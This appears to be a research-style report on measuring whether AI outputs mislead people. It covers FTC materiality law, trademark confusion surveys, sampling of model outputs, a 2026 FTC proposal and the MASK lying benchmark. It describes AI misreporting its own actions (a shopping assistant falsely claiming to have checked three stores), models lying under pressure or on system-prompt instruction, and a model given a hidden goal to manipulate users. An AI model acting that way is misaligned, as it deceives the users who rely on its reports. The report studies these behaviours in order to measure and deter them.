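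The decision doesn't have to be a purchase. The FTC's example is its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters. This broad definition suits AI outputs because many answers are free, and readers use them to make other decisions, such as whether to take a medicine or check another source. The FTC also takes people's preferences as given, so if shoppers care how many stores an assistant checked, it doesn't matter whether they have a good reason.

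The FTC often presumes that a claim is material, although a company can offer evidence that it isn't. The presumption covers express claims, claims the seller meant to imply, and omitted facts the seller knew or should have known buyers would need. It also covers claims that significantly involve health or safety, and usually those about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, effectiveness or cost. For other implied claims, the FTC promises "special caution" and may require evidence. It accepts a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more than comparable products without it.

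Both of the assistant's claims are express, and one is about cost, so the FTC would presume that they are material. The presumption for express claims is based on the idea that a business that pays to promote a claim probably thinks its customers care about it. But a language model, not anyone at the company behind the shopping assistant, chose the words "I checked three stores", and it also produces many details that customers may not care about. The presumption is therefore weaker for AI outputs than for advertisements, so it is worth testing.

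### Why trademark law mostly doesn't ask

Someone who sues over false advertising under the Lanham Act has to show that the false claim is material. A trademark owner has to show that buyers are likely to be confused, but usually not that the confusion would change what they buy.

This makes sense when buyers are wrong about who made a product, because they use brands to predict quality. But trademark law also covers mistaken beliefs about sponsorship and approval, which may not matter to anyone. A filmgoer might think a handbag company had approved a joke about its bags, but would have bought the ticket anyway.

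Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argued in *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010) that courts should presume materiality when buyers are confused about who makes a product or stands behind its quality, and require proof of it for other kinds of confusion. Rebecca Tushnet compared trademark law with false advertising law in *Running the Gamut from A to B* (2011) and argued that trademark law should adopt false advertising's materiality requirement.

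One reply is that confusion can harm a brand without affecting the sale in question. If the joke offends the filmgoer, they may blame the handbag company and avoid its bags later. Similarly, a reader who loses nothing by believing that the assistant checked three stores may learn to trust what it says about its own work, and rely on it later for a more expensive purchase. A survey about a single purchase would not detect this later effect.

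### How to test whether a claim matters

The easiest test is to ask people, "Would it matter to you whether the assistant had checked one store or three?" Many would probably say yes, but that would overstate the effect of the claim. The question draws attention to a detail they might otherwise have ignored, and they can say it matters without giving anything up. Some may say yes only because they dislike being lied to. Henn's objection to asking people what caused their perceptions also applies, because people may be no better at predicting what would change their choices. The question is more useful for ruling claims out, because a detail probably doesn't matter if few people say it would even after it has been pointed out to them.

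Researchers can test whether a claim affects a decision without asking people to explain their own behaviour. They vary the claim at random and observe what people choose. This is the control-group method with a decision as the outcome. Its main drawback is that testing each additional claim requires more respondents.

Conjoint analysis tests several features at once. Respondents choose repeatedly between offers that vary at random in features such as price, battery life and the number of stores the assistant checked. The researchers then find the score for each feature that best predicts people's choices. In a common version, the probability of choosing offer A over offer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*A − *V*B))), where *V* is an offer's total score.

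Suppose checking three stores instead of one adds 0.30 to an offer's score. If two offers differ only in this way, the chance that someone chooses the one with the wider search is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.30)), or about 57%, compared with 50% if both searches were equally wide. If each extra dollar in price lowers the score by 0.05, the wider search is worth 0.30 / 0.05, or $6.

That figure would probably be too high for ordinary users. A conjoint survey puts "stores checked: 3" next to the price, where it is hard to miss, while someone skimming the assistant's answer might overlook it. Conjoint analysis therefore estimates what a fact is worth to people who notice it. To measure how the sentence affects ordinary readers, researchers need to show it to them and observe how they shop.

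### Giving readers headphones to buy

A planned experiment, *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, uses a similar task. Each participant will complete nine simulated purchases of used electronics, choosing the best of five listings each time. Randomly chosen participants will be able to consult an AI assistant. This design tests whether having an assistant helps, whereas the headphones experiment would give everyone an assistant and vary what it wrote.

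Suppose researchers give each respondent $60 and ask them to buy a particular pair of headphones. The assistant has found them for $50. Respondents can buy them immediately or look at other stores' pages, one of which offers the same pair for $42. To make the choice realistic, the researchers send one in twenty respondents the headphones and whatever money they have left. The researchers ask about beliefs only after the purchase, since asking about stores earlier would prompt respondents to check them.

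One group of 300 people sees the original answer, and another 300 see a corrected version, "I checked one store, and others may charge less." The comparison is with an honest answer because the FTC's test is whether people would have chosen differently without the deception. If 180 people (60%) in the first group and 135 (45%) in the second buy immediately, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8. If those who buy immediately pay $8 more than they had to, the original wording costs readers an average of $1.20 each (0.15 × $8), though it also saves some of them time.

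In the previous section's invented figures, the original answer left 38 points more readers with the false belief than the corrected one did. If the wording affected purchases only through that belief, dividing 15 by 38 would show that the belief changed the decision of about 39% of the people who acquired it. But "others may charge less" also reminds people to shop around, which could change the behaviour of readers who never thought about how many stores the assistant had checked. The researchers should therefore report the 15 points as the effect of the wording and leave out the division.

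### Many harmless mistakes or a few serious ones

The share of people misled is a poor measure of how much harm an output does. In this table of invented results, the false medical answer misleads far fewer people than the headphones answer but could do much more harm.

| Output | Misled, per 100 readers | Decide differently, per 100 readers | Cost to each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones answer, when another store charges $42 | 38 | 15 | $8 |
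| Headphones answer, when no store charges less | 38 | 15 | None |
| False claim that a cold remedy is safe with the reader's blood pressure tablets | 2 | 1 | Possibly a hospital stay |

When no store charges less, the false belief is material because it stops people from looking for a lower price, but they lose no money and save some time. The 1983 statement treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept", so a regulator doesn't have to calculate each customer's loss. Researchers who want to know how much harm an output does, however, need to measure that harm separately from materiality.

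A developer who ranked these outputs by the share of people misled would fix the headphones answer first. Multiplying the average cost by the number of people affected would change the order, but it would require putting a price on a hospital stay. People who saw only the final score also couldn't tell whether it came from many small losses or one large one. Researchers should therefore report the share misled and the consequences separately.

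Rare mistakes are also harder to measure. In a group of 300, 2% is only six people, and chance could easily halve or nearly double that number. A survey about the cold remedy would need many more respondents, preferably people who take blood pressure tablets.

### AI review summaries and the decision to buy

In the University of California San Diego study of AI summaries mentioned in the background section, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tried to connect a distortion in AI text with a decision. Their paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary instead of the original review.

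To measure sentiment, the researchers had models summarise 1,000 electronics reviews from Amazon and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed about 26% of the time, averaged across reviews and interviews, though news reports gave this figure as a rate for product reviews. According to figures in an earlier version of the paper and in Alessa and colleagues' replies to peer reviewers, the rate across six models was about 22% for product reviews and 30% for interviews.

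A changed label doesn't mean that a summary is false. The earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a tablet review whose label changed from neutral to negative when it was summarized. The reviewer had praised the tablet at length but was returning it because it had too little storage. The summary mentioned the praise, the complaints and the return. It was gloomier than the review, but it would hardly have misled someone deciding whether to buy the tablet.

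UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, for the purchase test. People said they would buy the products, which included headsets and radios, in 84% of cases after reading the summaries and 52% after reading the originals. The "32%" is therefore a difference of 32 percentage points, and the summaries made people about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

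The result can't be applied to AI summaries in general because of how the researchers chose the examples. In the earlier version's tests of four models, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the Amazon summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. By contrast, *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation from March 2026, reports that AI review summaries systematically make sentiment more positive, and calls this "soft deception".

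The study's widely reported 60% hallucination rate is unrelated to the purchases, although Live Science connected the two. The researchers asked models whether news items published after their training data ended were true. The 60.33% figure matches the average rate at which three small models in the earlier version rejected true items. Among these models, Phi-3-mini rejected 91% and Llama-3-8B rejected 25%. They were small even by 2025 standards, so current models may do much better.

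The purchase test doesn't isolate the effect of false content. A summary is usually shorter and tidier than the original review, so even an accurate one might make people more willing to buy. Separating the two effects would require a third group that read accurate summaries of the same reviews. If 60% of that group said they would buy, for example, distortion would account for 24 of the 32 points and summarising for the other 8.

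Some studies of real markets come closer to measuring actual decisions. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month experiment on an Asian car sales platform, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. The researchers randomly varied the source label and framing of review summaries, included a control group that saw no summary, and distinguished dealer consultations from purchases. The same design could compare accurate summaries with distorted ones, though deliberately misleading car buyers would be hard to justify.

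*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* avoids that problem by studying past sales rankings on Amazon. After Amazon introduced AI summaries, sellers who manipulated their reviews rose further in the rankings than their competitors. This suggests that the summaries affected real purchases. But the study was not a randomized experiment, and the manipulators may have changed their tactics at the same time.

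### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on when AI companies deceive their users, as President Trump had directed in an executive order the previous December. According to a summary by Inside Privacy (2026), the proposal is based on the premise that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to be accurate, objective and useful. A company that steers its system toward an undisclosed aim, ideological or otherwise, may therefore be deceiving its customers, even if it is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Companies may be able to avoid liability through clear and prominent disclosure.

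The proposal generally excludes errors caused by technical limits. If the shopping assistant invented two store visits because of such an error, this theory would probably not apply. It could apply if the company had secretly built the assistant to favour one store.

The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal (FTC, 2026), and the public had until July 31 to comment. At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as proposed. Searches in December 2026 found no final version.

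The concern behind the proposal is reasonable. People use AI for financial, legal and medical questions, and FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that this makes the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue. Users can't easily protect themselves, since a single answer rarely reveals what the company trained the system to do. Even Sayyed, a critic of the proposal, agrees in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that people making important decisions should know if a system's aims differ materially from those they reasonably expect.

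Some objections concern law and policy, and no survey could settle them. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment by having the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats removing bias from a system as deceiving its users. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment re*, warn that replacing many regulators with one won't help if the resulting rules still burden innovation and expression.

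Other critics say that the FTC lacks evidence. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) argues that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. Sayyed objects that the FTC infers a single industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans, such as "Meet your thinking partner", which most people wouldn't take literally. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC would need evidence, such as surveys, that reasonable people understand the slogans as a specific promise. The proposal does cite a figure that over 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they expect a company to aim for in training. They may already assume that a chatbot balances accuracy against safety and the law.

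Sayyed also accuses the FTC of presuming that these hidden aims are material, despite its promise of special caution with implied claims. This objection is weaker when the implied claim is about accuracy, because accuracy is surely a central characteristic of a product that answers questions, and Sayyed accepts that the FTC may presume materiality for claims about performance. The objection is stronger when the supposed claim is that a company has no other aims, because people might not care about an aim that affects only a few answers on subjects they never ask about.

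Both sides also need a workable definition of accuracy. Sayyed points out that a request for marriage advice has no single accurate response, and suggests limiting the policy to things the FTC can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named. The FTC could verify the shopping assistant's claim about three stores.

### A survey to test the proposal

Gathering the missing evidence would require two experiments for each company, since companies' marketing and products differ. The first would test what people expect. Users of a company's chatbot would see the company's real marketing and a typical answer, while a control group would see the same material without the disputed slogan. Both groups would answer an open question, "What, if anything, do you think this company aims for when it decides how the chatbot should answer?" They would then say whether they think the company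 pursues each of several aims, such as accuracy, safety, avoiding discrimination, obeying state law and promoting sponsors, with "don't know" as an option.

If the two groups gave similar answers, people's expectations probably wouldn't come from the slogan. The company could still have misled people, because the rest of its marketing, or the product itself, could imply a promise. But if most people already expected the chatbot to avoid discrimination, the FTC could hardly argue that avoiding it goes against their expectations.

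The second experiment would test materiality. Participants would choose between two chatbots to help them with a paid task, such as comparing loans, and could spend time checking the chatbot's answers. Before choosing, each person would see either no information about the first chatbot's aims or one randomly chosen disclosure. Participants might read that the company adjusts answers to avoid discrimination, that the chatbot refuses some requests for safety reasons, or that it favours sponsors. An aim would be material if disclosing it changed which chatbot people chose or how often they checked its answers.

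Sayyed also objects that the proposal's examples of deception involve aims such as "equity", while it exempts some refusals regardless of whether users expect them. Including safety refusals in the survey would address this objection. If people reacted more strongly to the refusals than to the adjustments for discrimination, the FTC would have trouble defending that distinction on the evidence.

Neither experiment could establish whether companies are secretly steering their systems. Sayyed suggests that the FTC could investigate this by using its power to demand information from the companies.

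## Which people, which outputs, and how many misled readers are too many

To estimate how often an assistant misleads its users, researchers need to sample both those users and the assistant's answers. Showing that one answer about headphones misled 42% of respondents isn't enough. Someone also has to decide how many misled readers are too many.

### Choosing the right people

The population in a trademark case is usually prospective buyers, but Diamond and colleagues describe several surveys of other people. In a case about software for handling digital evidence, the survey needed people in law enforcement who might buy the software, but the expert questioned people who used photographs in police work and had no say in buying it. In a dispute about a toy, the respondents were the children who played with it, not the parents who paid for it.

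A population can also be too narrow. One expert surveyed runners and spectators at running events about the design of a running shoe. They probably knew shoe brands better than ordinary buyers did, so the survey would have exaggerated how many buyers recognised the design, by an unknown amount. A survey in a dispute involving the restaurant chain Hooters included no women, although they made up nearly a third of the chain's customers. A survey about a painkiller included only people who already used the plaintiff's brand. They could have been more or less easily confused than everyone else, so even the direction of the error was unclear.

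A population that is too broad is easier to fix than one that is too narrow, because the expert can analyse the relevant respondents separately if the survey identified them and included enough of them. Sometimes a broad population is right. Pell accepted a survey of the general public about Ever-Ready lamps and bulbs because almost anyone might buy one, but noted that the same isn't true of boats.

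The population for the shopping assistant is the people who use it, or might soon, to buy things like headphones. A survey of all online shoppers would include people who avoid AI assistants, perhaps because they distrust them. A survey of software developers would have the same problem as the one at the running events. Suppose the answer misleads 20% of experts and 50% of everyone else. If experts are 10% of users, it misleads 47% overall, but a panel that is half experts would give an estimate of 35%. Researchers can correct this by weighting the two groups to match their shares of users, as long as they asked respondents about their expertise.

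Some evidence suggests that such differences between users are real. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to end up with it.

Experience may matter less than whether users find out about mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the correct answers, and 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A shopper rarely learns that another store had the headphones for less, so long-standing customers may be no harder to mislead than new ones. Researchers should therefore record how long respondents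 have used the assistant and whether they have ever caught it in a mistake.

Age affects the choice of population too. If a school buys a chatbot tutor, the pupils are the ones who read its answers, so the survey has to sample pupils even though the school is the customer. The questions also have to suit their age. Diamond and colleagues warn against asking very young children about sponsorship or licensing, which they don't understand.

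The country where people are tested can also matter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The model had a hidden goal of changing their views or choices about public policy, finance or health. Its effects differed significantly between countries and between subjects, so a result from one country or subject may not hold in another.

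An online panel is generally good enough for comparing randomly assigned groups, but Diamond and colleagues consider it weaker for estimating a precise share of a population. A claim about "42% of our users" would therefore need a sample that represents those users.

### Why one answer is not enough

Respondents in the Union Carbide bulb survey and the shoppers who bought the bulbs all saw the same pack, so a survey of one label covers every copy. But a language model writes a new output for each prompt, and often a different one when the same person repeats the prompt. One customer may read "I checked three stores", another "after comparing prices across the web", and a third nothing about the search.

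If a psychologist tests memory with only one list of words, the result may depend on those words. The abstract of *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) says that researchers seldom account for the sampling of words or pictures, despite warnings since 1973, and that ignoring it produces substantial bias. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that researchers make the same error when they treat one output as typical of everything a model might write in reply to a prompt.

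The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the population of outputs is all the answers in which the shopping assistant misdescribes its search. Each answer misleads some share of its readers. That share averages 42% but varies with the wording, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between answers. Researchers draw *k* answers at random and show each one to *m* different readers.

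1. Write *μ* for the average share (0.42) and *τ* for the standard deviation between answers (0.20). The variance between answers is *τ*², or 0.04. Averaging over *k* answers divides it by *k*, which gives *τ*²/*k*.
2. If an answer misleads a share *θ* of all its possible readers, sampling *m* of them adds a variance of *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*m*, as in the calculation for a single answer.
3. The value of *θ* differs between answers. Since the average of *θ*² is *μ*² + *τ*², the average of *θ*(1 − *θ*) is *μ*(1 − *μ*) − *τ*², which is 0.2436 − 0.04, or 0.2036.
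4. Averaging over *k* answers divides this reader variance by *k* too. The total variance is *τ*²/*k* + [*μ*(1 − *μ*) − *τ*²]/(*km*).

With 600 readers, *km* is 600 however many answers the researchers use, so sampling readers adds 0.2036/600, or 0.00034, to the variance. Sampling answers adds 0.04 divided by the number of answers. With one answer, the standard error is √0.04034, or about 20 percentage points. With 60 answers, sampling answers adds only 0.04/60, or 0.00067, and the standard error is √0.00101, or about 3 points.

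| Design | Standard error of the assistant's average | Standard error for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer, 600 readers | 20.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 answers, 60 readers each | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 60 answers, 10 readers each | 3.2 points | 14.3 points |
| 600 answers, 1 reader each | 2.0 points | 45.1 points |

With one answer, the 95% interval for the assistant's average would run from about 3% to 81%. The researchers couldn't tell this from their data, because the usual formula for 600 readers gives a standard error of 2 points, which is about right for that one answer but ten times too small for the assistant's average. Recruiting more readers hardly helps, since even with a million of them the standard error would still be 20 points because only one answer was sampled. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) makes the same point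 about psychology experiments and cites a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but gave them only 12 items to respond to.

The 20 points in this example are invented, but *The Decision to Verify* gives some idea of real variation. When the chatbot was wrong, success varied more between questions (a standard deviation of 1.86 on the study's logarithmic scale) than between people (1.02). If the chance of getting the right answer started at 15%, it would rise to about 53% for a question one standard deviation easier, or to about 33% for a person one standard deviation better. The study attributes much of the variation between questions to one especially hard question, so the exact figures may not carry over to other questions.

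The calculation changes if the survey covers every output the assistant can give. If a company let its assistant choose only from 60 approved messages, for example, a survey of all 60 would have no error from sampling outputs. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a larger margin of error.

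Each answer in the sample needs its own control version without the false claim. Anything that affects both versions equally, such as a well-known product, then cancels out, and only differences in the claim's effect still add to the error.

### Drawing the sample of outputs

Ideally, researchers would draw answers at random from the assistant's usage records, with personal details removed. The sample would then reflect what customers ask. If researchers wrote the prompts themselves, or had another model write them, they might find more deception, but they couldn't say how often customers encounter it.

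They also have to say what they are counting. If the assistant misdescribes its search in 5% of its answers, and those answers mislead 42% of their readers on average, then about 2% of all readings mislead someone about the search. Both figures are correct, but a company would probably prefer to quote the 2%. A customer who reads 50 answers a month is also 50 times as likely to appear in a random sample of answers as one who reads a single answer. Such a sample is fine for estimating how often a reading misleads someone, but not for estimating how many customers the assistant has misled.

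For the same number of answers, using more prompts can give a more precise estimate than running each prompt more times. Suppose three quarters of the variance between answers (0.03 of the 0.04) comes from differences between prompts, and the rest from differences between runs. Sixty prompts with one run each give a standard error of about 3 points. Six prompts with ten runs each also produce 60 answers, but the standard error is √(0.03/6 + 0.01/60 + 0.2036/600), or about 7 points. The actual split has to be estimated from data. NIST found that models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set of logic questions. Results on the same question were more consistent for the table questions, but results varied more from one table question to another than between logic questions.

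*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to use such data to plan a study. Researchers first estimate how much variance comes from each source, then calculate the precision of different designs. The variance is hard to estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate this kind of variation precisely. It also warns that standard errors come out too small when the data fall into only a few groups. Researchers with only a handful of prompts should therefore be wary of even a properly calculated interval.

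Simonsohn (2025) disputes that experiments need many outputs, arguing in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten carefully chosen examples can be more than enough and that researchers should check whether each one has its effect for the supposed reason. One experiment on revealing other people's secrets used 20 pairs of stories and reported only the average effect. When Simonsohn and two colleagues plotted the pairs separately, nearly half showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where respondents may have revealed the secret in order to help.

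Simonsohn is right if the aim is to learn whether a phrase such as "I checked three stores" misleads people. Ten answers that use the phrase in different ways, with 60 readers each, would show whether the effect is consistent. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, also warn against relying on a single example, because the effect might come from some other feature of it. But ten answers chosen to test a phrase can't show how often the assistant misleads its customers. Measuring that takes a larger random sample, so researchers who want to learn both should run two surveys.

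### Conversations, personalised answers and updates

Long conversations are harder to sample, because no two are quite alike. Researchers can show a saved conversation to many readers, but those readers didn't ask the questions and may be harder to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that live conversations with a model persuaded people much more than a one-line statement of its answer.

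A better method is to have people talk with randomly assigned versions of the assistant, as in the last of the conspiracy experiments. In a similar study by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants had at least five exchanges with the model, while a control group read information cards. With 600 people and 600 conversations, the average would be as precise as in the last row of the table. But each conversation would have only one reader, so researchers couldn't tell whether someone was misled because of what the assistant wrote or because they were easy to mislead.

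Personalised answers raise the same difficulty, and they also make averages less informative. Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) quotes the law professor Lauren Willis, who warns that businesses can now divide up consumers and end up "deceiving all these little groups in slightly different ways". Suppose a shopping assistant gives 10% of its customers answers that mislead 90% of them, and gives everyone else answers that mislead 5%. The overall rate is 13.5%, which sounds modest but hides the 90% rate in the smaller group. To find such groups, researchers need to record which type of customer received each sampled answer, then recruit similar people to read it. If the assistant remembers past conversations, customers who consent could take the survey in their own accounts.

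An update can make any of these results out of date. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink as researchers collect more data from differences that don't, such as the choice of model. A thousand more answers from last month's version are weak evidence about this month's. Developers could rerun the sampled prompts after each update and compare the new answers with the log to see quickly whether false claims about the search had become more common. Developers would need new readers only if the wording or the number of false claims had changed noticeably.

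### What courts have counted as enough

No statute sets the percentage of buyers who must be confused for confusion to be likely. Pell's opinion accepting Union Carbide's figure of about 55% listed earlier cases in which 11.4%, 18%, 24% and 25% had helped to prove confusion. Later that year, the same appeal court considered a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. Interviewers had shown people near Chicago a sign for the restaurant and asked who was behind it, and 15% named Beefeater gin or another Beefeater drinks business. The trial judge had called this a small percentage, but the appeal court disagreed because the restaurant was open to the whole restaurant-going public. It added that the necessary percentage could vary from case to case.

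The lower end is less clear. In the Seventh Circuit's *Henri's Food Products Company, Inc. v. Kraft, Inc* (1983), 7.6% of 1,068 women thought that a salad dressing called Yogowhip came from the makers of Miracle Whip. The court held that this counted against Kraft, and compared it with other cases:

| Survey result | Dispute | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Beefeater gin and the restaurant | Enough, unless the restaurant produced contrary evidence |
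| 9% | Love's and Wuv's | "Questionable", and no infringement |
| 8.5% confused the names, 7.7% saw a business connection | Steinway and Grotrian-Steinweg | Strong evidence of confusion |
| 7.6% | Miracle Whip and Yogowhip | Evidence against confusion |
| 7.2% | K-Mart and The Mart | Unconvincing |

Some lawyers treat 15% as the practical dividing line, but Steinway won with about half that. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because few of these surveys had control groups. In the K-Mart case, 5.7% of respondents connected The Mart with an unrelated chain, Kings Department Store. Subtracting that from the share who connected it with K-Mart leaves only 1.5 points.

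The law also limits whose mistakes count. In deception cases, courts ask whether a practice would mislead reasonable consumers. In trademark cases, the standard is supposed to be a "substantial number of reasonable consumers", as Mark McKenna put it at an August 2026 conference that Rebecca Tushnet describes in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*. A substantial number can be well under half, because a minority of buyers can still be many people. At the same session, Andrew Michaels asked whether likelihood of confusion is a prediction about buyers or a judgment about how much confusion the law should tolerate. A survey can inform the prediction, but it can't determine how much confusion the law should tolerate or which of the misled buyers were reasonable.

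### Why there is no fixed threshold for AI

The 15% figure from trademark law doesn't measure harm, so it shouldn't be reused as the limit on how many people an AI system may mislead. Judges weigh a survey with the other evidence, so a plaintiff with a weak survey can win if the rest of the case is strong. They are also usually deciding whether a company may keep using a name, while an AI developer has easier fixes, such as rewording a sentence.

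The consequences of being misled also vary much more for AI outputs than for brand names, as the cold remedy and the headphones illustrate. The number of readers matters too, since 2% of 100 million readers is two million people. Some fixes also have drawbacks. If a developer stopped the assistant from describing its searches, customers would no longer be misled by false descriptions, but they would also lose the accurate ones.

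Developers should therefore set a limit for each kind of claim before they see the results, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it is to prevent. They should also require the whole confidence interval to fall below the limit. If the limit for claims about price is 10%, and a survey finds 7% with a standard error of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval reaches almost 11%, so the assistant hasn't yet passed. This requirement gives developers a reason to sample more answers. If only the estimate had to fall below the limit, they could test one harmless answer and stop.

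### When an AI agent does the buying

Some assistants now buy things without showing anyone the options. IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion*, an opinion piece, argues that this leaves trademark law with nobody to protect, because no human is there to be confused. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant quoted by Bloomberg Law, asks whether the reasonable consumer still makes the decision.

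A confusion survey needs a person who might be confused. If one program sends another the message "I checked three stores" and the second program then buys headphones, researchers have nobody to question about that message. They can still count how often such messages are false and record what the receiving programs buy as a result.

IPWatchdog also asserts, without evidence, that an AI shopper doesn't mistake one running shoe for another. Researchers could test this without asking the agent what it believes. They would tell the agent to buy a particular shoe, then randomly vary whether the other listings include a lookalike with a similar name or an unrelated shoe in its place. If the agent bought the wrong shoe more often when the lookalike was listed, the resemblance would be the likely cause.

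Customers still read claims before and after an agent shops for them. A customer may read beforehand that the agent "compares prices across the web", and afterwards get the message "I bought your headphones at today's lowest price." Either claim could leave a false belief that affects whether the customer returns the headphones or lets the agent make a larger purchase next time. Researchers can survey customers about both claims in the usual way and compare their answers with the agent's log.

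If the customer receives a parcel without reading anything, a survey can reveal only what they assume the agent did. Many may assume that it compared prices. No output caused that assumption, so it belongs in the control group's figure, even though the customer may have paid $8 too much. Researchers would have to measure the loss directly, by checking how often the agent's purchases depart from its instructions and how much the difference costs.

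## Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether it lies, and not only whether readers believe it. The most direct way is a belief-statement test, which compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question.

### How MASK works

The best-known test of this kind is MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the traditional philosophical definition of lying, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so the researchers count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

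MASK has 1,500 items, each built around a proposition with a known answer. One example on Scale Labs' *MASK*, the test's leaderboard page, is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test then works like this:

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to make a false answer tempting. It might ask for a press statement that would read better with a false figure.
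2. Separately, they ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two related questions. A model whose answers conflict has no belief on the subject, so it cannot count as lying about it.
3. A judge model reduces each response to a plain answer, such as "yes", "no" or a number. A hedge like "some people say" counts as no answer.
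4. A program compares the results. Write *S* for the statement under pressure, *B* for the belief and *T* for the truth. If *S* differs from *B*, the model lied. If *B* differs from *T*, the model was inaccurate.

Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and its beliefs with the truth, separates honesty from knowledge. A model that wrongly believes a zoo has mammoths, and keeps saying so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. Older tests such as TruthfulQA compare statements directly with the truth, so a model can improve its score just by learning more facts.

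In their original results, Ren and colleagues list ten models, seven of which lied on more than 40% of the items. Grok 2 had the highest rate, at 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest, at 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the correlation with honesty, because a model can be counted as lying only if it has a consistent belief, and larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often.

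To check MASK's automated labels, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role the prompt had given it, whether it had just told the truth. Its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases scored as clearly honest or clearly lying.

### What the scores look like now

Several models have since come close to the maximum honesty score, which is the share of items on which a model does not lie. The best scores on the leaderboard are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, scored 95.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page that charts Anthropic's published results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

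Progress has not been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often obeys a system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) that tells it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

A high honesty score also doesn't mean that a model usually tells the truth under pressure. Evasive answers count as honest, as do items on which the model has no consistent belief, and Scale Labs puts these at about 25% to 35% of responses. A model with a score of 96% may have told the truth outright on only 61% to 71% of the items. The researchers acknowledge in their announcement, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, that lies of omission count as evasion even though they affect what the user believes.

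The scores also don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because the prompt writers were trying to make seven particular models from 2024 lie. Newer models may lie less often when given the same prompts.

Companies have nevertheless used MASK to set limits. In 2025 xAI set a maximum lie rate of 50%. A week later, according to a critical post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it announced a coding model with a lie rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use that model as a general assistant. The company now uses a version called "MASK-Rectified" in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), and it corrected its MASK result five days after the card's original date.

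### Does the model believe the scenario?

MASK assumes that when a model answers the pressure prompt, it still holds the belief it stated under neutral prompting. Smith and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail because the pressure prompt may change what the model believes, or because the model may treat the prompt as an invitation to write fiction.

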